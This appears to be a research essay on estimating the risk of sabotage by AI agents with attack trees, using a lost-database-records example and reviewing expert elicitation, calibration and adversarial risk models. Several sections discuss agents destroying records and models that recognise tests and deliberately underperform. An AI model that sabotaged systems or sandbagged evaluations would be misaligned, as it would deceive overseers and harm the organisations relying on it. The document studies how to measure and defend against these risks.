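This method suits AI agents in some respects. Bishop and colleagues count anyone or anything that can alter the result as an insider, including an electronic voting machine, and they do not require bad intentions. A company can also read an agent's tools and permissions from its own settings. In the lost-records example, a model of the maintenance work would include every job that writes to the database, so the analyst would not have to think of each one.

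Bishop and colleagues checked their model against what the officials knew and did, but they did not compare the resulting tree with a list of attacks that had happened. The tree is complete only if the model is, and they stress that the results depend directly on the model's precision. For example, the recount appears in the model as a single step, so the tree does not show how someone could corrupt it.

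An agent that can run arbitrary commands is also less bound by the official process than someone who counts ballots in a supervised room. GitLab's accident happened during an emergency repair, which a model of routine maintenance might well leave out.

### Trees drafted by language models

Language models can draft a tree much faster than a team of specialists can, but it is hard to tell what the models missed. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 use very different standards for judging this.

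*ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services in which several AI agents read an application's code and draw attack trees for it. For seven sample applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps per application. A panel of language models scored the quality of the threats, trees and suggested countermeasures at 0.63 to 0.68 out of 1. The system was worse at matching its steps to known techniques, and the panel accepted only 29 percent of those matches. With a single request to the same underlying model, the panel accepted 63 percent, but this method covered fewer threats.

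Leo and colleagues measured coverage by checking whether the steps included every ATT&CK tactic. The steps for five of the seven applications did. A tactic counts as covered if the steps include just one of its techniques, so a tree can pass this test and still lack most of the ways to carry out an attack. Language models that judge other language models may also miss what those models missed. The system is designed for attackers from outside, so an analyst studying sabotage would have to change its instructions first.

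*Cybersecurity AI* (2026) judges models' attack graphs against a human expert's graph of the same security exercise. For one exercise, the expert's graph had nine nodes and each model's had between four and eight. GPT-4o left out key elements, while Claude Sonnet 4 included all the essential information. Both models are now old, but under this standard even a newer model would get no credit for finding a route the expert had overlooked.

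Other results are even less informative about missing attacks. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) tested eight models in 52 configurations on sorting threats into six standard categories. It concluded that larger models usually did better, but not by enough for reliable threat modelling. Sorting threats is also a different skill from thinking of them. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on the sensors of self-driving vehicles, reports that the chains of events its language model extracted were 100 percent complete, but this means only that the model produced a chain for every paper it read.

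*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) uses the most informative standard, a list of security weaknesses that developers deliberately built into two applications. The researchers' own tool, based on GPT-5, received diagrams and descriptions of the applications but not the list. At its best, it identified threats that covered 65 of the 70 weaknesses, compared with 39 for an established Microsoft tool. The Microsoft tool missed all ten weaknesses in one application's AI customer support.

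These weaknesses exist whether or not an expert thinks of them, which makes them a better standard than an expert's list. But irrelevant threats do not lower the score, and an expert had to decide whether each threat matched a weakness. GPT-5 might also have learned about the applications in training, although Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk. The test covers individual weaknesses rather than combinations. A tool could find both the over-broad clean-up job and the shortened retention period without noticing that together they destroy the records.

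### Would a second team find the rest?

Schneier advises showing a draft to other people. By extension, two teams could draw separate trees, and the overlap between them could indicate how many paths both teams missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking the fish in one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Adamov and colleagues report results that can be used to test this idea. On one application with 63 known weaknesses, a version of their tool that used some project documentation covered 54, and a version that used more covered 52. Together they covered 58, so they had 48 in common. An analyst who didn't know the true number would estimate it as 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 and conclude that the two versions had missed at most one weakness, when they had actually missed five.

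The estimate is wrong because it assumes that the two versions find weaknesses independently. If they did, only about 1.6 of the 63 weaknesses would be missed by both on average (9 × 11 / 63). But weaknesses that were hard for one version were also hard for the other, as expected when both use the same model. The large overlap was therefore weak evidence that the list was nearly complete. A second run was still worthwhile, because the two runs together found four more weaknesses than the better run alone.

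Separate groups of people can miss the same attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found that three independently designed benchmarks covered only a narrow part of its grid, and suggested that designers tend to choose the most visible kinds of attack. A company would probably learn more from a database administrator and an auditor than from two database administrators with the same training.

### Does a tree at least show where the gaps are?

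No method lists every attack, but an attack tree makes omissions easier to find and repair once someone has discovered the new technique. After reading GitLab's report, the analyst can see that the deletion command belongs under "deletion of the live records" and that it creates two new minimal attacks, one for each way of having no backup. The analyst can then check whether the existing safeguards stop them. A plain list of past incidents would not show these combinations.

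The tree gives no such help before the discovery. An OR gate with two leaves looks the same whether there are two ways to delete the records or twenty. When a search stops finding new attacks, the searchers may only have run out of ideas. Even a system's designers can miss paths, as AISI learned when two models solved its Zero Energy network without using a planted route.

Checks at the higher nodes of a tree can catch some attacks that are missing from its leaves. Suppose the company tries to restore its latest backup on a separate computer every week. The test will fail if the backup is unusable, whether the cause is a shortened retention period, a failed program or something nobody has considered. Similarly, an alarm for a sudden drop in the number of live records will go off regardless of which command deleted them. A company that can run only a few checks should therefore consider placing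 them at nodes that many paths must pass through.

This works only for attacks that pass through those nodes. If an agent gradually replaced correct records with false ones, the nightly backups would copy the errors. The number of records would stay the same and the test restoration would succeed, but the company could lose the correct data once the older copies expired. The lost-records tree covers only attacks in which the live records disappear, so the analyst would have to revise the tree's upper levels to include this attack.

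### A branch for "other paths"

An analyst can acknowledge the problem by adding a branch called "other paths" under an OR gate at the top. If an unlisted path succeeds with probability q, independently of the listed paths, the total probability becomes 1 − (1 − 0.104)(1 − q). With q at 0.02, the company loses its records with probability 0.122. With q at 0.2, the probability is 0.283, and most of it comes from the branch the analyst knows least about.

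Any particular value of q is hard to defend. The car experiments suggest that people give such a branch too small a share, and that the share depends on how many other branches they can see. An analyst could increase the share of "other paths" just by merging some of the named branches. Anthropic's claim that pathways missing from its list pose little risk has the same problem, even though it is made in words rather than as a number.

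Records of past attacks could provide a better estimate. If analysts had drawn trees before ten attacks, and two of the attackers had used paths that weren't in them, the company would have a rough idea of how often attacks fall outside its trees. No comparable record exists for sabotage by AI agents.

Repeated tests offer a partial substitute. Suppose testers instruct an agent to destroy the records in a copy of the company's systems and note its route in each of 50 runs. If five of the routes appear only once, a standard estimate of the chance that the next run takes a new route is 5 / 50, or 10 percent. The estimate applies to the same agent under the same conditions. It is weak evidence about a more capable model, or about one that behaves differently outside a test. It also includes new routes that fail, whereas q is the probability that something new works.

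Without such tests, the analyst can keep the branch but leave its probability blank. The 0.104 then applies only to the listed paths, and anyone who wants a figure for the total risk has to choose a value for q and explain the choice.

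## How reliable are the probabilities given to the steps?

The four probabilities in the lost-records tree are invented. A company could estimate real ones from records of past incidents, tests where an AI agent attempts the steps, or expert judgement.

| Source | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | Steps that also happen by accident | Few known cases of sabotage, and little trace of failed attempts |
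| Tests of AI agents | Steps that testers can stage in a copy of the system | Results apply only to the test conditions, and a model may hold back |
| Expert judgement | Steps with neither records nor tests | Estimates vary widely and are hard to check |

Small errors in the step probabilities can produce a large error at the top of the tree. If an analyst overestimates the probability of each of five necessary steps by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 7.6 times too high. Errors in random directions usually cancel in part. If each estimate is equally likely to be 1.5 times too high or too low, the product is off by a factor of only 1.5 in five cases out of eight. But an expert who overrates AI agents in general will probably overestimate all five probabilities.

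The lost-records tree is less sensitive because each minimal attack has only two steps. Raising all four probabilities by half roughly doubles the total, from 0.104 to 0.216.

### Incident records

A company's logs can supply good values for some leaves. If the company tries to restore its latest backup every day for 200 days and fails ten times, the backup was unusable on about 5 percent of days. The analyst also has to choose the period each probability covers, because an agent that can wait needs a failure to occur only once. A failure with a 1 percent chance of starting in any given week has a 41 percent chance of starting at least once in a year.

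Records of deliberate attacks are much poorer. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a SaferAI study by Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims can report only the attacks they noticed, and may keep quiet to protect their reputations. An analyst may therefore know of 20 successful attacks without knowing how many failed. The success rate is 50 percent if 20 failed and 2 percent if 980 did.

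Old records are also of limited use because the field changes quickly, according to *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*. This is especially true of AI agents, which have improved rapidly on AISI's simulated networks.

### What tests can show

Testers can estimate a leaf's probability of success by telling an agent to attempt the step many times in a copy of the company's systems. If 60 of 300 attempts succeed, the estimate is 20 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 16 to 25 percent. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments.

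If all 300 attempts at a step fail, its true success rate may still be above zero. A step with a 1 percent success rate would fail 300 times in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), so testers can be 95 percent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this upper bound is 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The calculation requires independent attempts. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the outcome depended entirely on the scenario. They would have only 30 independent results, and the upper bound would be 9.5 percent. The bound would also apply only to the conditions they tested, including the model version, its tools and its token budget.

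Upper bounds for separate steps can be multiplied only if the steps are independent. If an attack needs two steps, each with an upper bound of 1 percent, multiplying gives one in 10,000. But if the steps share a cause, such as the careless approver, both could succeed as often as 1 percent of the time. Combining bounds also lowers the confidence that all of them hold. The testers accepted a 5 percent risk of error for each bound, so they can guarantee only 90 percent confidence for two steps and 50 percent for ten.

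Testers could instead run the whole attack. If it failed 300 times out of 300, they could put its success rate at no more than about 1 percent without assuming anything about how the steps depend on one another. But lowering that bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed runs, compared with 600 when they tested the steps separately.

### When a model holds back

An agent may fail a test because it cannot do the task or because it held back. A model that recognises a test might deliberately underperform, or behave well only while it believes someone is testing it. Success is easier to interpret, since an agent that completes a step 60 times in 300 has shown that it can. If an agent might be holding back, its measured success rate is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often it could succeed.

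If the agent succeeds with probability p when it tries, and holds back in a share h of the test runs, the testers measure p × (1 − h). With no successes in 300 runs, they can put an upper bound of about 1 percent on this product. If the agent held back in 90 percent of the runs, p could be as high as 10 percent, and if it held back every time, p could be anything. With more runs, the testers could tighten the bound on the product, but they still wouldn't know h. The runs also may not be independent, because a model with a policy of holding back would follow it in all 300.

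The same problem affects tests of whether an agent would attempt sabotage without being told to. Testers need separate evidence about h, such as whether the model does worse on dangerous tasks than on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. Anthropic's claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities plays a similar part in its argument about misalignment.

### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Strigini (1996) gives the standard test in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*: x percent of the predictions that a well-calibrated person makes with x percent confidence turn out to be true. If a well-calibrated expert gives each of 50 steps a 20 percent chance of success, about ten should succeed.

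Estimates can be well calibrated without being informative. An expert who knows that one in five steps succeeds on average could give every step a 20 percent chance and be perfectly calibrated, but these estimates would not help anyone tell easy steps from hard ones.

People tend to be overconfident, so they give ranges that are too narrow. Strigini describes an experiment in which engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before it collapsed. Their predictions fell into two groups, and the embankment collapsed at a height between them, outside the 95 percent limits of both. People who estimate the risk of sabotage rarely find out, as these engineers did, that they were wrong.

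A single outcome cannot confirm or refute a probability. In *Bias and noise in security risk assessments*, de Wit, Pieters and van Gelder (2023) give the example of an event with a stated probability of 15 percent, which is compatible with the event happening or not happening. Checking the figure would require many similar cases, and de Wit and colleagues doubt that security incidents are ever similar enough.

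Even when there are similar cases to compare, rare events provide little data for checking estimates. Suppose one expert puts the risk of sabotage at 0.1 percent a year and another puts it at 1 percent. Ten years without sabotage would have a probability of 99 percent if the lower estimate were right and 90 percent if the higher one were, so those ten years would do little to show which expert was right. It would take about 330 years without sabotage to favour the lower estimate by a factor of 20. Several hundred similar companies could together collect that much experience in a year, but they would have to be sure they had not overlooked any sabotage.

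Strigini argues that people develop reliable judgement only if they see many similar problems, learn the correct answers, and have evidence relevant to those answers. A database administrator may meet all three conditions for backup failures, but nobody meets them for deliberate sabotage by AI agents. A company should therefore ask the administrator about the parts of the tree that resemble ordinary work, and treat any answers about an agent's intentions as much weaker evidence.

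### How well do security experts estimate?

Karlzén, Bengtsson and Hallberg (2018), in *A Test of Structured Threat Descriptions for Information Security Risk Assessments*, asked 14 researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Agency to rate 23 threats to a fictional company. The raters agreed much less about probability than about severity. Agreement between individual raters on probability was somewhere between 0.06 and 0.28, where 1 means perfect agreement. This may be partly because 79 percent of the ratings were in the two lowest categories, which cover probabilities up to 5 percent. When nearly all threats get similar ratings, even small differences between raters lower this measure considerably.

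The researchers also rated the same threats in a structured form, with separate fields for the attacker, the weakness, the action and the asset. This did not improve agreement overall, although the three participants who considered themselves most expert seemed to agree more about severity. The result is a reason not to assume that a neat diagram produces better numbers, but it is only indirect evidence about attack trees, because the participants still gave one probability for each whole threat instead of estimating its steps.

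Dividing an attack into steps can also help avoid two errors in estimating combined probabilities. According to Strigini, people tend to overestimate the probability that A and B both happen, and to underestimate the probability that at least one of them does, because they start from the probability of A and adjust it too little for B. An expert who estimates the probability of a whole attack at once could make both errors. With a tree, the analyst asks only for estimates of the leaves and calculates the combined probabilities at the gates.

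The wording of a leaf can also affect the probability it is given. Adding conditions cannot make an event more likely, but people often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In a survey by de Wit and colleagues that varied how much detail each case contained, security professionals showed clear signs of this error and of overconfidence. A leaf described as "a faulty migration by a contractor during the December freeze" might therefore receive a higher probability than "a faulty migration", even though the second description includes the first.

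Choosing experts by their experience, as companies often do, may not make the estimates more reliable. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (Holm, Sommestad and colleagues, 2014) compared 271 participants in four cybersecurity surveys and found no significant correlation between calibration and either experience or self-rated expertise. Agreement with the other participants did correlate significantly with calibration, at 0.41 on average. An analyst could therefore give somewhat more weight to estimates near the middle of the group, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 17 percent of the variation in calibration.

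### Weighting experts by their results

Expert elicitation is the structured collection of probability estimates from experts. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a method, first proposed by Cooke and others in 1988, that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. It works like this:

1. Alongside the questions of interest, each expert answers calibration questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn.
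2. For each quantity, the expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90 percent of the time.
3. The analyst calculates an accuracy score, which is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance.
4. The analyst multiplies this by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product determines the expert's weight, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight.

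A well-calibrated expert who answers ten questions should miss the true value about once. The probability of three or more misses is 7 percent, and the probability of five or more is only 0.2 percent. Experts cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving very narrow ranges, because accuracy scores typically differ by factors of thousands or more, while information scores, which reward narrow ranges, differ only by a factor of about three.

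Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of the 320 experts had an accuracy score above 0.05, though all were established in their fields. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, the scores of nine experts ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. When all nine experts' estimates were weighted equally, the combined estimate scored 0.044. The method gave weight to only two experts, and the resulting estimate scored 0.928.

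That comparison is biased in the method's favor, because it used the same questions to set the weights and to test the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) raises this objection to an earlier finding that the method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. A fairer test uses some of the questions to set the weights and the others to score the result. Eggstaff and colleagues did this for 62 studies, and *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century sea-level rise”* cites their results in support of the method.

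Another problem with the accuracy score is that it assumes the questions are independent. Simulations in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) showed that when questions are related, a test meant to reject 5 percent of well-calibrated experts can reject up to 68 percent. For three real studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 related questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

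A company could use the method for an attack tree by asking experts to predict test results, such as how many times in 100 a new model will complete the migration step. Testers would then run the trials and compare the results with the predictions. But if all the questions concern one model and it turns out to be unusually capable, every expert will be wrong in the same direction. Questions about several models and kinds of task would be better. Even then, a good score would show only that an expert can predict what agents are able to do, and would be little evidence of how well the expert can estimate whether an agent would attempt sabotage.

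Language models can also serve as the experts. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) reports an experiment that used Cooke's method to weight several models' answers to exam questions. Weighting the models separately for each subject was slightly more accurate than giving each model a single overall weight, but only with enough calibration questions. With fifty per subject, the combined answers were right 87.4 percent of the time, compared with 86.8 percent for the overall weights. With five, they were right 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.5 percent. Estimates of sabotage risk are harder to weight this way because there are no known correct answers to check them against.

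### SaferAI's nine risk models

SaferAI's study, published in December 2025, shows how much work it takes to fill a model with expert estimates. The study is about misuse, but an analyst of sabotage would have the same difficulty finding values for the steps. For the study, Murray and colleagues built nine risk models, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They calculate the expected yearly loss in each model by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack.

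The model breaks down an attack's probability of success into a probability for each of several tactics from the ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network and then moving between its computers. An attack must succeed at every tactic in the model. Experts estimate the probability that each tactic will work given that the previous one has, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

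The study uses two benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, which Murray and colleagues ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities from programmes that reward people for reporting them. An expert might have to estimate how likely an attacker is to break into a network with help from an AI model that can solve a given task and all easier ones. The benchmarks are sometimes only loosely related to the attack, since neither tests social engineering (manipulating people).

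Murray and colleagues ran a Delphi study for one of the nine models, which covers a ransomware attack on a small company. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, discuss them and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They asked each expert for 50 estimates, one for each of the model's ten factors at each of five levels of AI capability. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between them. The experts met in an online workshop between the two rounds of estimates.

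The experts' answers differed much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers or the amount of damage, than for probabilities. The spread for quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. This may reflect real uncertainty about more capable AI, but a probability cannot exceed 1, which limits how far experts can disagree about it.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some took much more account of their uncertainty than others. This check doesn't measure calibration, because the whole group could be far from the truth.

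### Simulated experts

For the other eight models, Murray and colleagues got the estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they instructed to answer as five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. A human expert then checked the estimates for implausible values.

They compared these simulated experts with the human ones on the ransomware model. The simulated probability estimates were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because these differences multiplied, the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the simulated ones. The agreement on probabilities is encouraging but does not show that either group was right, especially as both could start from the same baseline values for attacks without AI.

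The simulated experts also disagreed less among themselves. Five versions of one model can agree because they share the same mistakes, so Holm and colleagues' finding that agreement goes with good calibration may not apply here.

In two of the nine models, the estimated risk was lower with the AI of the time than without AI. This was partly because the simulated experts sometimes argued that AI would hinder a skilled attacker. They also often gave much narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the expected loss. For quantities, the study uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6, so lowering the top of the range lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. For example, if the most likely damage is $50,000 and the range is $10,000 to $1 million, the mean is about $202,000. If the top of the range falls to $200,000, the mean falls to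 about $68,000.

In seven of the nine models, AI increased the risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, though they think the results can help compare risks and set priorities. Their caution is justified, because most of the numbers come from simulated experts and nobody has data on real attacks to check them against. The estimates for the best AI are also out of date, since they describe the AI systems available in October 2025.

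### Are attack trees too detailed?

Murray and colleagues concluded that attack trees "capture the wrong level of abstraction" for this work. An attack tree would describe one particular network, but data about particular networks is scarce, and AI may help attackers more against some networks than others. A detailed tree would also need many estimates, including how the steps depend on one another, and experts might be unable to supply them all.

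The first two objections are much weaker for a company testing its own agent. It cares about one network, and it can produce data by running tests in a copy of it. The number of estimates is still a problem. A tree with 30 leaves needs 30 probabilities, and it has 435 pairs of leaves that might depend on each other.

SaferAI's models resemble shallow attack trees. An AND gate joins the tactics, and some tactics divide into techniques under an OR gate or a "choice" gate, where the attacker can try only one technique. With a shallow tree, experts answer fewer questions, but each one is harder. If an attacker has to move between computers five times, the expert has to combine all five moves into a single probability, which is the kind of mental arithmetic Strigini warns about. A company could keep the tree shallow where it has to rely on experts and add detail where it can run tests.

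### Carrying uncertainty to the top of the tree

Suppose the company knows only a range for each leaf in the lost-records tree:

| Leaf | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Over-broad clean-up job | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Faulty migration | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Shortened retention | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Unnoticed backup failures | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The simplest method is to calculate the result once with all the lowest values and once with all the highest, which gives an interval from 0.035 to 0.198. The method works because raising the probability of a leaf can never lower the result in a tree of AND and OR gates with independent leaves. But the interval does not show which results within it are more likely.

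Monte Carlo sampling estimates how likely different results are. A computer picks a random value from each leaf's range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely and the picks are independent, the middle 90 percent of the results lie between about 0.06 and 0.15. This is narrower than the full interval because the four leaves are rarely all near the top of their ranges at once.

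This method assumes that the picks are independent, but if one expert supplied all four ranges, that expert's errors probably go in the same direction. If the four values always rose and fell together, the middle 90 percent of results would run from 0.04 to 0.19. Murray and colleagues allow for this by choosing one expert at random for each run and drawing all the values from that expert's estimates, which keeps an optimist's or a pessimist's answers together.

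Fuzzy values suit vague statements such as "about three days". Each possible value gets a plausibility from 0 to 1. In an example from *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, one number could be 3 (plausibility 1) or 2 (plausibility 0.4), and another could be 5 (plausibility 1) or 6 (plausibility 0.6). If these are the days needed for two successive steps, the total could be eight days in two ways, 3 + 5 or 2 + 6. Each sum is as plausible as its less plausible part, so 3 + 5 gets 1 and 2 + 6 gets 0.4. Eight days takes the higher of these, 1. Seven days (2 + 5) gets 0.4 and nine days (3 + 6) gets 0.6.

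Degrees of plausibility are easy to obtain from people who dislike giving probabilities. But they do not predict how often anything will happen, so nobody can check their calibration. If a step takes six days, that does not make a plausibility of 0.6 right or wrong, and neither do the results of a hundred such steps.

*QuADTool* (Dorfhuber, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that carries statistical bounds through the tree. Each leaf has an estimate x, a margin of error ε and a probability δ that the true value lies outside the margin. At an AND gate with two children, the new margin is x₁ε₂ + x₂ε₁ + ε₁ε₂. Suppose about 300 test runs of each step give estimates of 0.2 for the clean-up job and 0.3 for shortened retention, both with a margin of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence. The estimate for the pair is then 0.06, with a margin of 0.0275. The confidence falls to about 90 percent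 because both estimates must be within their margins.

Confidence falls quickly as the tree grows. With 16 leaves, each estimated at 95 percent confidence, the probability that all the estimates are within their margins is 44 percent. The result at the top may still be within its margin when one leaf is not, but the method no longer guarantees it. To guarantee 95 percent confidence for the whole tree, the analyst would need about 99.7 percent for each leaf. For a leaf with no successes in testing, that means about 570 runs instead of 300 to get the same upper bound of 1 percent.

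Dorfhuber and colleagues tried the program on a tree for gaining access to a digital power meter. They replaced the five known leaf probabilities with estimates from 1,000 simulated attempts each. The result and the true value were both about 46 percent, and the result had a 77 percent confidence range of 34 to 58 percent.

The program's range is wider than it needs to be. At an OR gate, an error in one alternative matters less if the attacker is likely to succeed through another, but the program's rule makes the margin larger when that happens. Calculating the same tree twice, first with every leaf at the end of its margin that makes the attack least likely and then with every leaf at the other end, gives a range of about 42 to 50 percent with the same confidence. An analyst whose tree has only AND and OR gates and no shared leaves can therefore get a narrower range with this simple interval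 method, while still using QuADTool's rule for the confidence.

None of these methods can correct a biased input. Suppose the clean-up job succeeds 60 percent of the time when the agent tries, but the agent held back in two thirds of the test runs, so the testers measured 20 percent. More runs would give them a narrower range around the wrong value. If the other three leaves are correct, the true probability of losing the records is 0.237, which is above the top of the interval calculated from the table.

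The bias can also change which attacks look important. With the measured value, the clean-up job combined with backup failures is not on the Pareto front, because the migration combined with shortened retention beats it. The true value gives the clean-up pair a probability of 0.06, twice that of the migration pair.

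## What changes when the attacker chooses its path?

The probabilities in the lost-records tree apply only if the agent tries the steps. Whether it tries them may depend on what the company does. A saboteur that finds one route closed may take another, whereas a disk's chance of failing doesn't depend on anyone's risk analysis.

Suppose an analyst expects a saboteur to combine the clean-up job with shortened retention 70 percent of the time, and to choose each of the other three minimal attacks 10 percent of the time. The probability of losing the records is then 0.7 × 0.06 + 0.1 × (0.03 + 0.02 + 0.01) = 0.048. The company then locks the retention setting, so both attacks that rely on it fail. If the analyst keeps the other figures the same, the risk appears to fall to 0.003. But an agent that knows about the lock would switch to the best remaining attack, the clean-up job with the backup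 failures, which has a probability of 0.02. The lock still reduces the risk from 0.048 to 0.02, but the remaining risk is almost seven times what the analyst calculated.

### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts argued about this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the new US Department of Homeland Security had to divide its money among many possible threats. For bioterrorism, the department used a probability tree with 18 stages. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, by Brown, Carlyle and Wood, describes how experts estimated the probability of each choice terrorists or the government might make.

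In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the use of probabilities but doubted that any single method would be enough. They considered an attack's expected consequences a useful first indicator of risk, calculated by multiplying the probability of the attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and the damage it would do. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and saw "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards. On this view, an analyst can be uncertain about a terrorist's next target in the same way as about a storm's path.

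Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that attackers may act on information the analyst lacks, or on the analysis itself. If experts rank five attacks from most to least likely, a terrorist who knows the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The terrorist would then choose the third, which would make the ranking wrong. Another terrorist, with no idea what would work, might pick the attack that the experts thought most likely to succeed. Any ranking would then come true, even a randomly generated one.

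Keeping the analysis secret would not solve the problem. In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two attacks. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.3 and attack B with probability 0.6, and a successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one of the attacks, or to 200,000 for each. An attacker with only these figures would pick B, so defending only B would save an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives, against 480,000 from splitting the defence.

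Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. B will work with probability 0.6, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise, the attacker tries A, which still has a 0.3 chance of success. The split defence now saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 lives. Defending only B still saves 540,000, because it does nothing against A. The defender's best choice therefore changes to the split defence, even though the estimates of 0.3 and 0.6 were correct.

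The attacker's research matters only if it could change the attacker's choice. Suppose the research could move B's probability to 0.4 or 0.8 and A's to 0.25 or 0.35. B would remain the better attack in every case, so the defender should concentrate on B.

Ezell and Collins (2011), in *Letter to the Editor*, responded that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that a method would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) quoted these objections in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*. They answered that analysts cannot consider what only the terrorists know, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim.

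The counterexample disproves the claim that attackers and natural hazards need no different treatment. It does not show how often the usual method wastes money in practice, so part of the letter's complaint stands. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. An analyst who knew about the attacker's research could give A a 0.4 probability of being the attack, and an ordinary calculation would then show that the split defence saves more lives in expectation. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker might learn. Their objection is strongest when the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, and a company may well be in that position with an AI agent.

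Ezell and Collins also defended the analysts' forecasts, citing a US military programme that aimed to predict crises with 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied with a quote from an evaluation of the programme, which found that naive models came close to that target by relying largely on past events. But a model that used only past values would miss every start and end of a conflict. Similarly, someone who always predicts that an agent with a clean record will do no harm tomorrow can be right for years but will miss the first act of sabotage.

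### Why past success rates can mislead

Even a long record of attacks may give the wrong idea of which path is easiest. Brown and Cox invented this one:

| Attackers | Attack A succeeded | Attack B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both groups. A has the higher overall rate because well-trained attackers usually chose it. A defender who had only the totals would strengthen the defences against A. If that drove the attackers to B, each group's success rate would roughly double.

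If AI models choose their own paths and the analyst pools the results, the success rate for each step could partly reflect which models chose it. This would happen if, for example, capable models usually picked a migration and weaker ones a clean-up job. Testers can avoid this by telling every model to attempt every path and by keeping each model's results separate.

### Models in which the two sides take turns

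Brown and colleagues replaced the experts' guesses about terrorists' choices with a calculation. The defender invests first. The attacker sees the investment and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then responds with whatever the investment has made available, such as stockpiled vaccines. In simplified form, they look for:

min over investments d, max over attacks a, min over responses m of [damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)]

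In their numerical example, the best investment for a budget of 3 limits the damage from three possible attacks to 6, 8 and 7 before any response. The defender can then respond in two ways. One reduces the damage from the second and third attacks by 1 each, and the other reduces the damage from the second attack by 2. If the defender divides its effort equally between the two responses, the second and third attacks each do 6.5 damage. The model assumes that the defender cannot tell which attack is under way. If it could, it would choose the right response each time, and no attack would do more than 6 damage.

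In the same example, experts' estimates can lead to a bad investment. A cheaper option leaves damage of 10, 5 and 7 from the three attacks before any response. If experts give these attacks probabilities of 10, 50 and 40 percent, the cheaper option looks better because its expected damage is 6.3, compared with 7.4 for the investment above. But an attacker who sees that option in place will choose the first attack and do damage of 10.

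Newswise's *Risk analysts propose new ways to assess terrorist risk* describes a similar finding by Gregory Parnell, Christopher Smith and Frederick Moxley of the US Military Academy. In their bioterrorism model, published in January 2010, the defender also decides first, then the attacker, then the defender again. The model works out the attacker's decisions from the information and the defender's choices revealed over time. When they compared this approach with standard probabilistic analysis, they found that treating an adversary's decisions as chance events can change the ranking of risks and may make the total risk look too low. Part of the reason is that an average over the attacker's options cannot exceed the worst of them.

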